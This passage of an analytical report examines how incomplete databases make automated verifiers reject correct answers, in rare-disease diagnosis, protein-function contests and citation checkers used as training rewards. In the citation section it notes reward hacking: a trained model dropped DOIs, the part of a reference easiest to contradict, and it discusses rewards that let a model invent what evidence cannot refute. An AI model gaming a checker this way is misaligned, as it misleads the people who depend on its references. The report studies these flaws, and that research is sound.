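| New evidence about a variant | 54 | 22% | 1.1% |
| Better analysis | 109 | 45% | 2.3% |

The first two rows involve missing entries and together account for 55% of the gains. The third is closer to a matching error, because the knowledge was already available.

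*GREGoR*, an account of a US research programme, gives more weight to new knowledge, attributing the success of reanalysis largely to newly discovered disease genes and newly described symptoms linked to known ones. More than a third of the 83 papers it mentions report such discoveries. But a research programme that looks for new disease genes will find more of them than one that waits for others' discoveries to reach a database.

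A single discovery can solve previously unsolvable cases. Researchers described ReNU syndrome, a developmental disorder, in 2024. *Diagnostic yield of genome sequencing for children with intellectual disability* includes a patient with the syndrome who would probably not have received a diagnosis before then. A verifier using a 2023 database would have rejected the correct answer for this patient.

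At least 1.6% of these patients had a disease whose gene link was missing from the earlier databases. The true share may be higher, because Talos can find only what the databases contain now, and some of the 4,494 people who remain undiagnosed may have diseases that researchers have not yet described. The original laboratories were not necessarily wrong, because a negative genetic test normally means that the laboratory found no explanation, not that the patient has no genetic disease. Orphanet has a code for people who remain undiagnosed after a full investigation. The mistake arises when a program treats "no explanation found" as if it meant that a proposed diagnosis is false.

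### Grading the support for a diagnosis

CausalOdyssey avoids that step in one part of its design. After the symptom score has produced 30 candidate diseases, Gemma 4, an open language model from Google, rates how well each one explains the patient. It can cite biological pathways from a database called Reactome. A program then checks whether the cited pathway has a recorded connection to the disease. The final score is

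$$0.6 \times \text{symptom score} + 0.4 \times \text{Gemma's rating} + b$$

with both scores scaled to a maximum of 1. The bonus *b* is 0.15 for a pathway tied specifically to disease, 0.05 for a general pathway that involves one of the disease's genes, and 0 if there is no connection. A correct diagnosis without a recorded pathway can therefore lose up to 0.15 to a rival, but it stays on the list. This matters because the system has no Reactome entry for 1,283 of the 5,250 genes in the HPO's table.

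Chen's results support the decision not to reject a diagnosis for lack of a pathway. The system's first choice was correct for 46.4% of patients when the pathway was disease-specific, 25.9% when it was general, and 35.6% when there was none. The first choice was correct more often with no pathway than with a general one, perhaps because diseases without a recorded pathway differ in other ways.

In a separate step, Gemma produces a verdict on the first choice. Its input includes the pathway result, the expected symptoms missing from the chart, and the patient's symptoms that the database doesn't list for the disease. The verdict doesn't change the ranking.

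| Verdict | Patients | First choice correct |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | 638 | 51.4% |
| Flag as doubtful | 330 | 15.5% |
| Refute | 140 | 12.1% |

A verifier that rejected only the refuted diagnoses would reject about 17 of roughly 396 correct ones, a false-negative rate of 4%. Rejecting the doubtful ones too would raise the rate to about 17%. Chen also tried a fixed rule that refutes a diagnosis if the chart lacks a symptom that every patient should have, or if there is no pathway and the patient has unexpected symptoms. Of the diagnoses this rule refuted, 27.5% were correct, more than twice the share among those Gemma refuted. The same missing information leads to fewer wrong refutations when a model weighs it than when a rule treats it as decisive.

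Absence from the database still counts heavily elsewhere in the system. For 340 of the 1,122 patients, the correct disease was not among the 30 candidates, so Gemma could not confirm it. For about 56 of these patients, none of their symptoms matched those the database recorded for the disease's gene. Chen attributes the losses mainly to the scoring formula and the system's candidate list rather than to missing data. An older program, LIRICAL, placed the correct disease in its top 30 for 183 of the 340.

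Another component suggests which symptom the doctor should check next. It makes the closed-world assumption about each disease's symptoms. To test it, Chen hid two of each patient's recorded symptoms and counted how often the component suggested one of them. It did so 0.6% of the time, compared with 1.2% for a symptom picked at random from those recorded for the leading disease. Chen also calculated the success rate if a suggestion had counted as correct whenever the system's own database listed the symptom for the patient's disease. It would have been 17.3%, almost thirty times the rate measured against the patients' charts.

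DeepRare, a diagnostic agent from 2025, draws on more sources. It searches medical literature, case collections and the web, proposes several diseases, and then checks each one against the evidence. If it rules out all of them, it searches again. It is therefore less likely to miss a disease because one database omits it, although a disease that nobody has described will still be missing from every source. Its tests covered patients with 2,919 different diseases, well under half the number on Orphanet's list.

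### One recorded diagnosis per patient

DeepRare's main test score is the share of patients for whom its first proposal matches the recorded diagnosis. Any other proposal scores zero, however good the evidence for it. The developers also had doctors review the system's reasoning, and the doctors agreed with 95.4% of it. Doctors can recognise a well-supported proposal that differs from the recorded diagnosis, but they are too slow to review every answer.

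RareBench also compares each proposal with the patient's recorded diagnosis, and the score depends on how strict the comparison is. When Chen accepted only the same disease, including its equivalent in another database, CausalOdyssey's first choice counted as correct for 25.6% of patients. When Chen also accepted diseases with the same immediate parent in Mondo, the figure was 35.3%. The looser rule avoids penalising a system when two databases divide a disease differently, but it can also accept a wrong answer, since two diseases with the same parent may involve different genes and need different treatment.

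The recorded diagnosis may be incomplete. *Diagnostic yield of genome sequencing for children with intellectual disability* recommends considering reanalysis for some people whose existing genetic diagnosis doesn't fully explain their condition. If a system correctly proposed a second disease for such a patient, a verifier that accepts only the recorded diagnosis would mark it wrong.

Like the medical tests drawn from a knowledge graph, RareBench provides almost no evidence about unlisted answers, because it includes only patients whose diagnosis has a code in one of the databases. Of the 340 patients whose disease CausalOdyssey failed to shortlist, 99.9% had a disease in its database.

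### The case for strictness

A strict rule has a lot in its favour here because most proposals that lack support are wrong. Of the diagnoses that Gemma refuted, 88% did not match the patient's recorded disease. The reanalysis results also suggest this. If a program had attributed each of the 4,735 unsolved cases to a gene with no known disease link, the evidence so far would support at most 78 of those answers, and only if the program had picked the right gene each time.

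Some recorded links are also false. *Reanalysis of genomic data in rare disease* notes that larger population databases have repeatedly provided evidence against variants that researchers had associated with disease, and that expert reviews of gene links can overturn existing diagnoses. Since even reviewed links can be wrong, unreviewed ones deserve more doubt. Orphanet's requirement of two patients excludes the first person with a new disease, but it also keeps out many coincidences.

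Mondo illustrates the harm of wrong diagnoses with fibrodysplasia ossificans progressiva, a disease in which muscle and other soft tissue turns to bone. Doctors initially misdiagnose 87% of patients, 67% have unnecessary biopsies, and 68% receive inappropriate treatment. Biopsies are especially harmful because injury can trigger new bone growth. But the databases list this disease and many of the conditions that doctors mistake it for, so a rule against unlisted diagnoses would not have prevented those errors. The example better supports requiring evidence about the individual patient than requiring a database entry.

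Strictness also limits the work for specialists, who have to review each candidate a program reports. In tests on 1,089 people, Talos found 90% of the known diagnoses when it had both parents' data, while reporting an average of 1.3 variants per case. It would have reported many more if it had included variants in genes with no established disease link.

Talos makes up for its strictness by repeating the analysis every month. After the first run, it reports only about one new variant per 200 cases each month, or about 24 for a group of 4,735 patients. If the program misses a correct diagnosis today, a later run can still find it once the databases have been updated. When a verifier is used for training, its wrong rejections can be corrected this way only if someone keeps the rejected answers and trains the model again.

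## Protein function prediction contests

Since 2010, teams in the Critical Assessment of Functional Annotation (CAFA) have predicted what proteins do. The organisers then wait for laboratories to publish new findings, which they use as the answer key. This key still lacks many correct answers, and biologists have disagreed about whether the gaps only distort the scores or also make the ranking of methods wrong.

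### Predict, wait, score

Proteins are cheap to sequence, but finding out what they do takes experiments. UniProt, the main public protein database, has more than 250 million sequences, and according to *Predicting protein functions using positive-unlabeled ranking with ontology-based priors*, experiments have established the functions of only a few of them. Curators record these functions with the Gene Ontology, a shared vocabulary of more than 50,000 terms for a protein's molecular activity, the biological processes it takes part in and its location in the cell.

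The first CAFA contest compared 54 methods (Radivojac, Clark and colleagues, 2013, *A large-scale evaluation of computational protein function prediction*). The fourth compared 148 methods from 70 research groups (Ramola, De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues, 2026, *On the state of protein function prediction*). The organisers release a set of sequences, and each team returns a list of terms for each protein, with a confidence score for each term. The organisers usually wait four to six months after the deadline before scoring the predictions (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *LAFA*). For the fifth round, for example, they set the deadline at 21 August 2023 and planned the final scoring for about January 2024.

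Proteins that gain new records during the wait become the test set. Only records based on experiments count, as PROTEA's *CAFA Evaluation Protocol* explains. Many other records come from computer programs, so scoring against them would partly measure how well programs agree with each other.

The test leaves out proteins that gain no records, so predictions about them don't affect a method's score. But once a protein gains a record, the scoring counts any predicted function missing from its records as wrong.

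### How the score changes as records arrive

Precision here is the share of a method's predicted functions that the records contain, and recall is the share of recorded functions that the method predicted. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The contest's main score is Fmax, the best F1 a method achieves at any confidence threshold. To find it, a program discards all predictions below a threshold, calculates F1 for the rest, and repeats this for other thresholds. Phan and colleagues space the thresholds 0.01 apart.

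The scoring also accounts for how the terms relate to each other. "Serine/threonine protein kinase activity" is a type of "protein kinase activity", so a method that predicts the first automatically predicts the second. If the records contain only the general term, the method gets credit for the general term, but the specific one still counts as an error. Phan and colleagues give specific terms more weight because general ones are easier to guess.

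Suppose a protein has four functions, but laboratories have recorded only one. Method A predicts three of the four, including the recorded one. All its predictions are true, but its measured precision is one third. Method B predicts only the recorded function. The table leaves out relations between terms and assumes that the function A missed is the last one laboratories discover.

| Functions recorded | A's precision | A's recall | A's F1 | B's F1 |
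|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 67% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 100% | 75% | 0.86 | 0.40 |

The missing records make A's precision look too low and its recall look too high. They also put B ahead at first, although A is the better method. If the second function that laboratories found had been the one A missed, A's F1 would have fallen from 0.50 to 0.40 before it rose.

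Fmax can reduce the advantage of cautious methods. If A is most confident about the recorded function, a strict threshold removes its other two predictions and A also scores 1.00. But that threshold would be a bad choice for anyone using A to find new functions, because it discards two correct predictions.

### Whether the ranking survives

Dessimoz, Škunca and Thomas argued in *CAFA and the Open World of Protein Function Predictions* (2013) that missing records distort the contest's results by making a method appear to produce more false positives than it does. Gaudet and Dessimoz repeated the warning in *Gene Ontology* (2016).

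Jiang, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *The impact of incomplete knowledge on the evaluation of protein function prediction*, set out to measure the distortion. Two of the four authors, Iddo Friedberg and Predrag Radivojac, help run CAFA. They compared the experimental records in Swiss-Prot, the part of UniProt that curators review by hand, from January 2011 and January 2014. They also worked out how a method's score changes when records arrive. If the new records number ρ times the old ones, and the method predicted the same share *R* of both, then

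$$\Delta F_1 = F_1\,\rho\,\frac{2R - F_1}{2R + F_1\,\rho}$$

A method with a precision of 40% and a recall of 50% has an F1 of 0.44. If the number of records then doubles and the method had predicted half of the new ones too, its F1 rises to 0.62. If it had predicted a quarter of them, its F1 rises only to 0.46. Jiang and colleagues consider a lower recall on new records more realistic, because methods learn from limited and possibly biased data. In their simulations with 50 old and 50 new records, adding the new records changed F1 much less when the recall on them was halved.

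They also simulated repeat scoring with real data and concluded that large evaluations are "meaningful and almost surprisingly reliable". However, F1 can stay stable when large errors in precision and recall cancel out. In the example, F1 moves from 0.44 to 0.46 while measured precision rises from 40% to 60% and measured recall falls from 50% to 37.5%. The effect of new records also depends on the score. Halving the recall changed their effect much less for semantic distance, which is based on how much information the wrong and missed terms carry.

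The formula helps explain when a ranking will hold as new records are added. A method's F1 rises if the share of new records it had predicted is more than half its current F1 (22% in the example) and falls if the share is less. One method can therefore overtake another by predicting more of the functions that laboratories have yet to confirm.

Huttenhower and colleagues (2009) found that missing records distort comparisons between prediction methods. They built a much fuller reference for one process in baker's yeast, the formation and upkeep of mitochondria, which supply cells with energy. Methods scored better against this reference than against the incomplete records, but some improved more than others. Comparisons based on the incomplete records were therefore unreliable, even between methods trained on the same data.

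Hibbs, Myers and colleagues (2009), an overlapping team, report related experiments in *Directing Experimental Biology*. In April 2007, the yeast database listed 106 genes for this process. Three prediction programs together proposed 183 more, and the researchers tested yeast strains that each lacked one of these genes. They found mitochondrial faults for 123 of the genes (67%). A verifier that relied on the 2007 list would have marked all 183 predictions wrong. The researchers then added their findings to the training data, tested another 52 predictions and confirmed 17.

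Some of these results may be false positives, because removing a gene can disturb mitochondria indirectly. Of 48 genes chosen at random, 12 also tested positive. But even if a quarter of uninvolved genes test positive, about 46% of the 235 predictions would still be right.

The researchers also found 135 genes whose role in this process was already documented in published papers but missing from the database. Altogether, the list grew from 106 genes to 341, so the original list had about 31% of the genes in the final one.

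The best evidence that rankings hold as records accumulate comes from CAFA's fourth round. The organisers let records accumulate for five years, longer than in any other round, and Ramola and colleagues report that the ranking of methods stayed stable in the traditional tests. This suggests that a few more years of records would not change the result much. It is weaker evidence of how the methods would rank against a complete reference, because if laboratories keep studying the same kinds of function, a method that is good at predicting other kinds can remain underrated for years.

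Research on knowledge graphs gives another reason for caution about small differences between methods. *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption* (2022) analyses tests in which a model ranks possible answers and is scored by where the listed answer comes. Suppose a question has ten correct answers, only one of them listed, and the score is 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on. A perfect model puts all ten at the top in random order and averages only 0.29. A model that recognises each correct answer half the time still averages about 0.22, because it places fewer unlisted answers above the listed one. The perfect model is twice as good at recognising answers but scores only 0.07 more, a difference small enough that chance could reverse it in a short test.

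### Evidence that a prediction is wrong

Recording what proteins do not do can reduce the damage. The Gene Ontology has a "NOT" label for this, much as Orphanet marks symptoms that a disease never causes. Gaudet and Dessimoz give the example of STRADA, a human protein that looks like a protein kinase, an enzyme that attaches phosphate to other proteins. Experiments show that STRADA lacks this activity, so curators have recorded that it is not a protein kinase.

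A negative record for a general term also rules out all the more specific terms. If a protein is not a protein kinase, for example, it cannot be a tyrosine protein kinase. Positive records apply in the other direction, so a tyrosine protein kinase is also a protein kinase. The database also has a code for when a curator looked for information and found none. If a protein has no record at all, nobody has reviewed the literature on it.

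Negative records can be disputed too. The database lists the plant protein ARR2 both as involved in the response to the hormone ethylene and as not involved, because two laboratories got different results, possibly from different growing conditions. A more serious limitation is that curators mostly use "NOT" for functions they would have expected a protein to have. Most false predictions therefore have no negative record, and a contest that scored only recorded positives and negatives would leave them unscored.

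Laboratories can produce many negative results at once by testing every gene for the same function. *The CAFA challenge reports improved protein function prediction and new functional annotations* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) describes such experiments in CAFA's third round. Researchers screened the genomes of a yeast and a bacterium for genes involved in forming biofilms or in movement. The round's experiments produced new annotations for more than 1,000 genes. The organisers could then measure how well each method identified the genes with a given function. A gene that shows no effect in such a screen is a much better negative than a gene nobody has tested, although a screen can miss a real effect.

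Scoring only well-studied functions follows the same reasoning. Huttenhower and colleagues published their yeast reference for others to use, but a result for mitochondria may not apply to other processes. Hibbs and colleagues found that different programs could be equally accurate while predicting different kinds of genes, so the choice of function can affect which program looks best.

Researchers can estimate the effect of gaps that nobody can fill. Gaudet and Dessimoz suggest deleting some of the known records and repeating the analysis, or comparing successive releases of the database. If removing a tenth of the records changes the winner, the winner's lead is not reliable. However, random deletions could make the results look more reliable than they are, because real gaps are very uneven.

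*Evaluating completeness, coherence, and consistency of genome-scale function annotations* checks whether a method's predictions for a whole genome are biologically plausible together. This can expose faults even when some proteins have no record, though a plausible set of predictions can still be false.

### Proteins with incomplete records

CAFA's traditional tests use proteins with no earlier experimental records, or none in the aspect being scored. In the second case, for example, curators may know where a protein is in the cell but not what it does there. The reports on the fourth and fifth rounds add a "partial knowledge" test for proteins that already had experimental records in the scored aspect and then gained more. This test directly measures whether a method can find what an existing list omits.

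Such omissions are common. Among the yeast predictions without earlier evidence in the literature, Hibbs and colleagues confirmed 53% of those for genes that already had another known function and 51% of those for genes with none. Having one known function therefore did not indicate that a gene's list of known functions was complete.

Methods do worse on the new test, and Ramola and colleagues found the methods' rankings less stable there. Scores from LAFA, a server Phan and colleagues built to run CAFA-style tests continuously, show a similar drop. PROTEA, one of the entrants, published these results for records that appeared between September 2025 and March 2026. The scores are a weighted form of F1.

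| Method | No earlier records | Records in other aspects only | Partial records in the same aspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEA | 0.477 | 0.482 | 0.215 |
| TransFew | 0.428 | 0.485 | 0.230 |
| FunBind | 0.441 | 0.451 | 0.205 |

PROTEA leads on proteins with no earlier records, and TransFew leads on the other two groups. We can't tell how much of the low scores in the last column is due to the methods and how much is due to the answer key. The remaining functions of a well-studied protein may be harder to predict, but six months of new records will also leave many true predictions unconfirmed.

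A new database entry can also describe an old discovery. Gillis and Pavlidis (2013) found in *Characterizing the state of the art in the computational assignment* that many of the most informative predictions in the first round were either based on known sequence similarity or were "post-dictions" of findings already in the literature. A method could get credit for a post-diction by finding an old paper before the curators did. To check for this, De Paolis Kaluza, Ramola and colleagues (2026) also scored the fifth round's predictions against a strict set of unpublished annotations in *Advances in Protein Function Prediction from the Fifth CAFA Challenge*, and repeated the scoring with intermediate database releases. Friedberg announced the sixth round in October 2025 in *The Sixth Critical Assessment of protein Function Annotation*, and it again uses delayed scoring.

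### Why a training reward can't wait

Predictions don't change after the deadline, so a contest's organisers can score the same files after six months and again after five years. LAFA makes scoring more frequent by storing each method as a self-contained program and evaluating its predictions with each new database release, about every eight weeks.

In reinforcement learning, each update depends on the rewards for the previous responses. Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments took 500 training steps. With an eight-week wait at each step, they would have taken about 77 years. A developer could collect many more responses per step and take fewer steps, but most of the responses would still get no verdict. Swiss-Prot has at least 550,000 proteins, and LAFA's test set contains the 7,401 that gained experimental records over about six months, little more than 1% of the total.

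Phan and colleagues propose that UniProt's curators keep some new records private, so that the LAFA benchmark could score a new method immediately. This would work for occasional tests, but a model trained on the verdicts would gradually learn the private records, and they would no longer be a fair test. The private records would also be incomplete.

A developer could instead train a model only on data from before 2020 and reward it for predicting functions that laboratories recorded later. The rewards would be immediate because the later records already exist, and many functions missing from the 2020 database would now count as correct. But the model must not have been trained on the later papers, which rules out most current language models. True functions that laboratories still haven't recorded would also go unrewarded.

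Some protein researchers therefore change how the model learns from missing records. *Predicting protein functions using positive-unlabeled ranking with ontology-based priors* uses positive-unlabelled learning, which treats recorded functions as positive examples and unrecorded ones as a mixture of true and false. This method does not have to treat every unrecorded function as an error, though it cannot tell which ones are true. It also needs an estimate of how many are true, and a poor estimate can make it too harsh or too lenient.

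## Citation checkers that look references up in databases

Laboratories can take years to confirm what a protein does, but a program can look up a reference in seconds. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* that "a cited reference exists or it does not." That is true, but a checker can establish only whether a reference matches a record in its databases. It will therefore fail a real book that no database lists.

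### From a reference to a verdict

Goyal used such a checker as a training reward in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a student report for a Stanford course on reinforcement learning. The checker is a modified version of an open-source tool that Abbonato (2026) describes in *CheckIfExist*.

The program first splits each reference into title, authors, journal, year and DOI, if there is one. A DOI is a permanent code that a publisher registers for a work, usually with an agency called Crossref. The program looks the DOI up in Crossref and compares the titles. If there is no DOI, or the lookup fails, it searches Crossref and OpenAlex, a free index that combines Crossref's records with other sources. Each candidate gets the score

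$$\frac{2t + a}{3} + y + 0.3\,j$$

where *t*, *a* and *j* measure from 0 to 100 how similar the titles, authors and journals are. The bonus *y* is 40 for the right year and less for a near miss. A reference passes if its score reaches 70 and its title is similar enough.

A real title with the right year scores at least 107, so it passes even if the model invented every author. But a real paper can fail if the model attaches another paper's DOI, because a DOI that leads to the wrong title scores only 50.

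### What a missing record costs

For a response with *N* references, the main part of Goyal's reward is

$$\frac{N_{\text{found}} - 2N_{\text{not found}}}{N}$$

A response with no references gets −1. Another term subtracts up to 0.1 for sentences without a citation.

Suppose a response cites one real work, and the checker finds it with probability *q*. The checker finds the work only if the databases contain it and the program matches it. The citation term then averages *q* − 2(1 − *q*) = 3*q* − 2, which is negative when *q* is below two thirds. At *q* = 0.5, citing a real work earns −0.5 on average.

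GRPO compares responses with each other, so a negative reward doesn't by itself discourage citing. The single real citation still does better than no citation if *q* is above one third. In a longer list, adding a real work raises the expected reward only if *q* exceeds the share of the other references that pass. For example, a work with *q* = 0.5 helps a response in which 20% of the references pass and hurts one in which 80% pass. As a model improves and more of its references pass, adding a real work that is hard to find becomes more likely to lower the expected reward.

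The double weight matters less than it seems to. If a share *v* of the references pass, the term is 3*v* − 2 with the double weight and 2*v* − 1 with equal weights. GRPO cancels out this difference when every response cites something, apart from the small effect of the uncited-sentence term. The double weight does change the value of citing nothing, which now scores higher than any list in which less than a third of the references pass. If the reward were a sum instead of an average, each reference would contribute 3*q* − 2, and the model would gain by dropping every work with *q* below two thirds.

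Goyal set the reward for an empty list at −1 to stop the model from avoiding penalties by citing nothing. But the untrained model averaged −1.56 and the best trained version −1.31, so an empty list would have earned more than the model's average throughout training. The model did not learn to return empty lists, and its average number of references rose from 7.2 to 7.7. It may have produced too few empty lists to learn from them.

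### What the trained model cited

Goyal trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,479 questions about COVID-19 and tested it on 40 other medical questions, with four responses to each. The share of references that the checker rejected fell from 85.5% to 76.7% after 750 training steps, then rose to 79.7% by the end. At step 750, accepted references had risen from 168 to 287, and the reward had improved on 30 of the 40 questions. A model with 70 billion parameters did better without this training, with 68.5% rejected.

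Some of the gain may come from how the model wrote its references. The share with a DOI fell from 54% to 14%, and a real paper can pass on its title if the model leaves out a wrong DOI. In one example, the untrained model gave eight references on irritable bowel syndrome, and the checker rejected four because of their DOIs. One of the four was a 2011 paper on gluten by Biesiekierski and colleagues, who did publish a gluten trial that year. The checker also rejected a web page from the Gastrointestinal Society in the trained model's list. It probably would have done so whether or not the page existed, because Crossref and OpenAlex mainly list scholarly works.

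On a test set of 47 references, the checker accepted no invented ones and rejected about 7.7% of the real ones. That is only about three references, so the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 20%. Goyal attributes these rejections to short titles, conference proceedings and preprints without a journal version. Goyal also ran six checks for reward hacking, such as duplicated references and padding, but none tested whether the references rejected in training were real.

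The trained model also favoured famous sources. Mentions of the *New England Journal of Medicine* rose from 68 to 89. When asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the untrained model cited a study on that subject, while the trained model cited better-known papers on anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. Goyal points out that the reward ignores relevance. Gaps in the databases would encourage this shift, but a model also remembers famous papers best, so the shift might have happened even with a complete database.

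### Works the databases lack

*Analysing the coverage of the University of Bologna's bibliographic and citation metadata* (2025) compared the university's publications with OpenCitations, an open index built largely from Crossref's records. The table covers works that have a DOI, a PubMed number or an ISBN.

| Type of work | Share in OpenCitations |
|---|---|
| Journal articles | 91.7% |
| Conference papers | 53.2% |
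| Book chapters | 19.9% |
| Monographs | 4.3% |
| Critical editions | 1.6% |

Some of the missing books may be in the index without their ISBN, and a title search could find those. But when the researchers searched Crossref by title and author for works with none of the three identifiers, they found only 18% of them.

Andreose, Heibi and colleagues (2026) found in *Assessing and Comparing the Coverage of Italian Publications in OpenCitations* that OpenCitations contained, on average, about 40% of the publications of six Italian universities. For monographs, critical editions and translated books, coverage was below 10% in at least five of the six. At Bologna, OpenCitations covered 43% of the records, which is close to this average and more than the subscription databases Scopus (36%) and Web of Science (32%) covered.

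OpenAlex also depends heavily on DOIs. Chavarro, Alperin and Willinsky (2025), in *On the Open Road to Universal Indexing*, searched OpenAlex for 47,625 journals that use Open Journal Systems, a free publishing program, and found at least one article from 71% of them. OpenAlex included 97% of the journals with Crossref DOIs, but 41% of those without them that were also missing from Scopus and the Directory of Open Access Journals. It included 74% of journals published only in English and 64% of those published in one other language. For journals from low-income countries, the share was 47%. A journal counted as included if OpenAlex had just one of its articles, so the share of articles covered must be lower.

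Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond openness*, found that OpenAlex included 37% of 1,987 leading Chinese-language journals, ranging from 70% in biology to 8% in literature. It had only 24% of the articles in the journals it included. Coverage was best for 2000 to 2015. More than 94% of the articles it had came from a Microsoft index that has since closed.

If a model cited one random article from those Chinese journals, *q* would be about 0.24 and the citation term would average −1.28, which is worse than citing nothing. Models mostly cite better-known works, so their *q* is probably higher. It will be lowest for a model that knows the literature of a field or language the databases cover poorly.

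### Real works that checkers flag

Published checkers also flag many works that the databases do contain. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five tools on 104 references checked by hand, of which 71 were sound and 33 were invented or had serious errors.

| Tool | Sound references flagged | Problem references missed |
|---|---|---|
| HalluCiteChecker | 20 (28%) | 15 |
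| Hallucinator | 28 (39%) | 4 |
| CheckIfExist | 34 (48%) | 2 |
| RefChecker | 36 (51%) | 1 |
| HalRef | 53 (75%) | 9 |

CheckIfExist's 48% is far above the 7.7% for Goyal's version. The test sets differ, and the original CheckIfExist also warns about wrong authors or journals, while Goyal's version checks only whether a work exists. Badalova and Mayr blame poor extraction from PDFs, incomplete records and limited coverage, but they don't say how many errors each caused.

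*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), which corrects the author's own earlier study, does separate the causes. The earlier study had reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced to any work. Its program had read the references from PDFs, where a DOI could run into the next word. Of the 939 supposed phantoms, none was an invented reference, 652 led to the cited work, and 208 matched no reference and were probably fragments of tables and captions.

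For the correction, İlter read the references from the papers' source files and found that 13 of the 9,012 (0.14%) were invented. The program had left 326 references for review by hand. Of these, 207 were real works that it had failed to match or whose entries had become damaged. Another 79 were blog posts, theses, technical reports and similar items, which the databases often don't list, and only 19 were scholarly works missing from the databases. Matching errors therefore outnumbered missing entries in this field, but the opposite could easily be true in a field that mostly cites books.

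Zhao and colleagues found that missing database entries were more common than matching errors among 111 million references. Their first search failed to find 4.9% of the references. Removing items that weren't academic works reduced this to 2.33%, and repairing badly extracted titles reduced it to 1.54%. They also searched Google Scholar, then compared the remaining unmatched rate with the rate before ChatGPT. They attributed only the increase to language models, rather than treating every unmatched reference as invented. They estimated that there were 146,932 invented citations in 2025 across four collections of papers. This method can estimate a total but can't show whether a particular reference is real.

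### When a rejection is good evidence

Heavy penalties are easy to defend when a model invents most of its references. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), Topaz, Zhang and colleagues asked models without web search to supply a missing reference for medical passages. In 55.4% of responses, the title matched no paper in any of four indexes. The rate was 35.3% for the five models released in 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, partly because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time, and penalties can encourage that kind of caution.

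Invented references in published papers also lend false authority to medical claims and waste the time of readers who look for them. Badalova and Mayr cite an audit that found an invented reference in one of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and one of every 277 in early 2026. Review catches few of them. Zhao and colleagues compared preprints with their published versions and found that 85.3% of the unmatched references remained.

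As with answer keys, rejections become less reliable as the model improves. Suppose a checker catches every invented reference and rejects 7.7% of real ones, as Goyal's did in the small test. If 85% of a model's references are invented, only about 1% of the rejections are mistaken. The share of mistaken rejections rises to 13% if a third of the references are invented, and to 59% if one in twenty is. If only 0.14% are invented, the rate İlter found in published surveys, 98% of the rejections would be mistaken. So the same checker could provide a good reward for Goyal's model but a poor one for a model that rarely invents references, and it would be a terrible basis for accusing an author.

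### More databases, an unresolved verdict and human review

Adding a database helps only if it contains works the others lack. Abbonato's tool also searches Semantic Scholar, but Goyal removed that database because it changed no verdicts on the 47 test references and slowed training. In Topaz and colleagues' study, by contrast, searching OpenAlex recovered 548 real works from outside medicine. Library catalogues would be more useful for books, and the Wanfang database, which Zhang and colleagues used for comparison, would be better for Chinese articles.

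A checker can also return "unresolved", much like the third label for claims that an encyclopedia doesn't address. İlter also separates "not found" from "not checked", so that a failed connection never counts as evidence against a reference. A training program could leave unchecked references out of the reward. Giving a zero to every reference that isn't found would be riskier because, like Binary RAR, it would let a model invent whatever the evidence doesn't contradict. Goyal's model had already learned to leave out DOIs, which are the easiest part of a reference to contradict.

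People should check flagged references themselves before punishing anyone. In 2026 ACL, a leading conference on language technology, rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted because they cited works that don't exist, but only after experts had reviewed every automated flag. According to *CiteAnchor* (2026), the machine learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS also passed flagged references to human reviewers that year. ICLR treats invented references as an ethics violation and rejects the paper. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, recommends that tools explain each flag so that a person can check it. In one part of that audit, the most common problem was a mismatch between the publisher's data and the printed reference.

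Four responses to each of Goyal's 1,479 questions would contain about 45,000 references, too many for anyone to review every verdict during training. A developer could instead check a few hundred of the rejected references by hand at several points in training and record how many are real, and how many of the real ones are books, works in other languages or works without a DOI.
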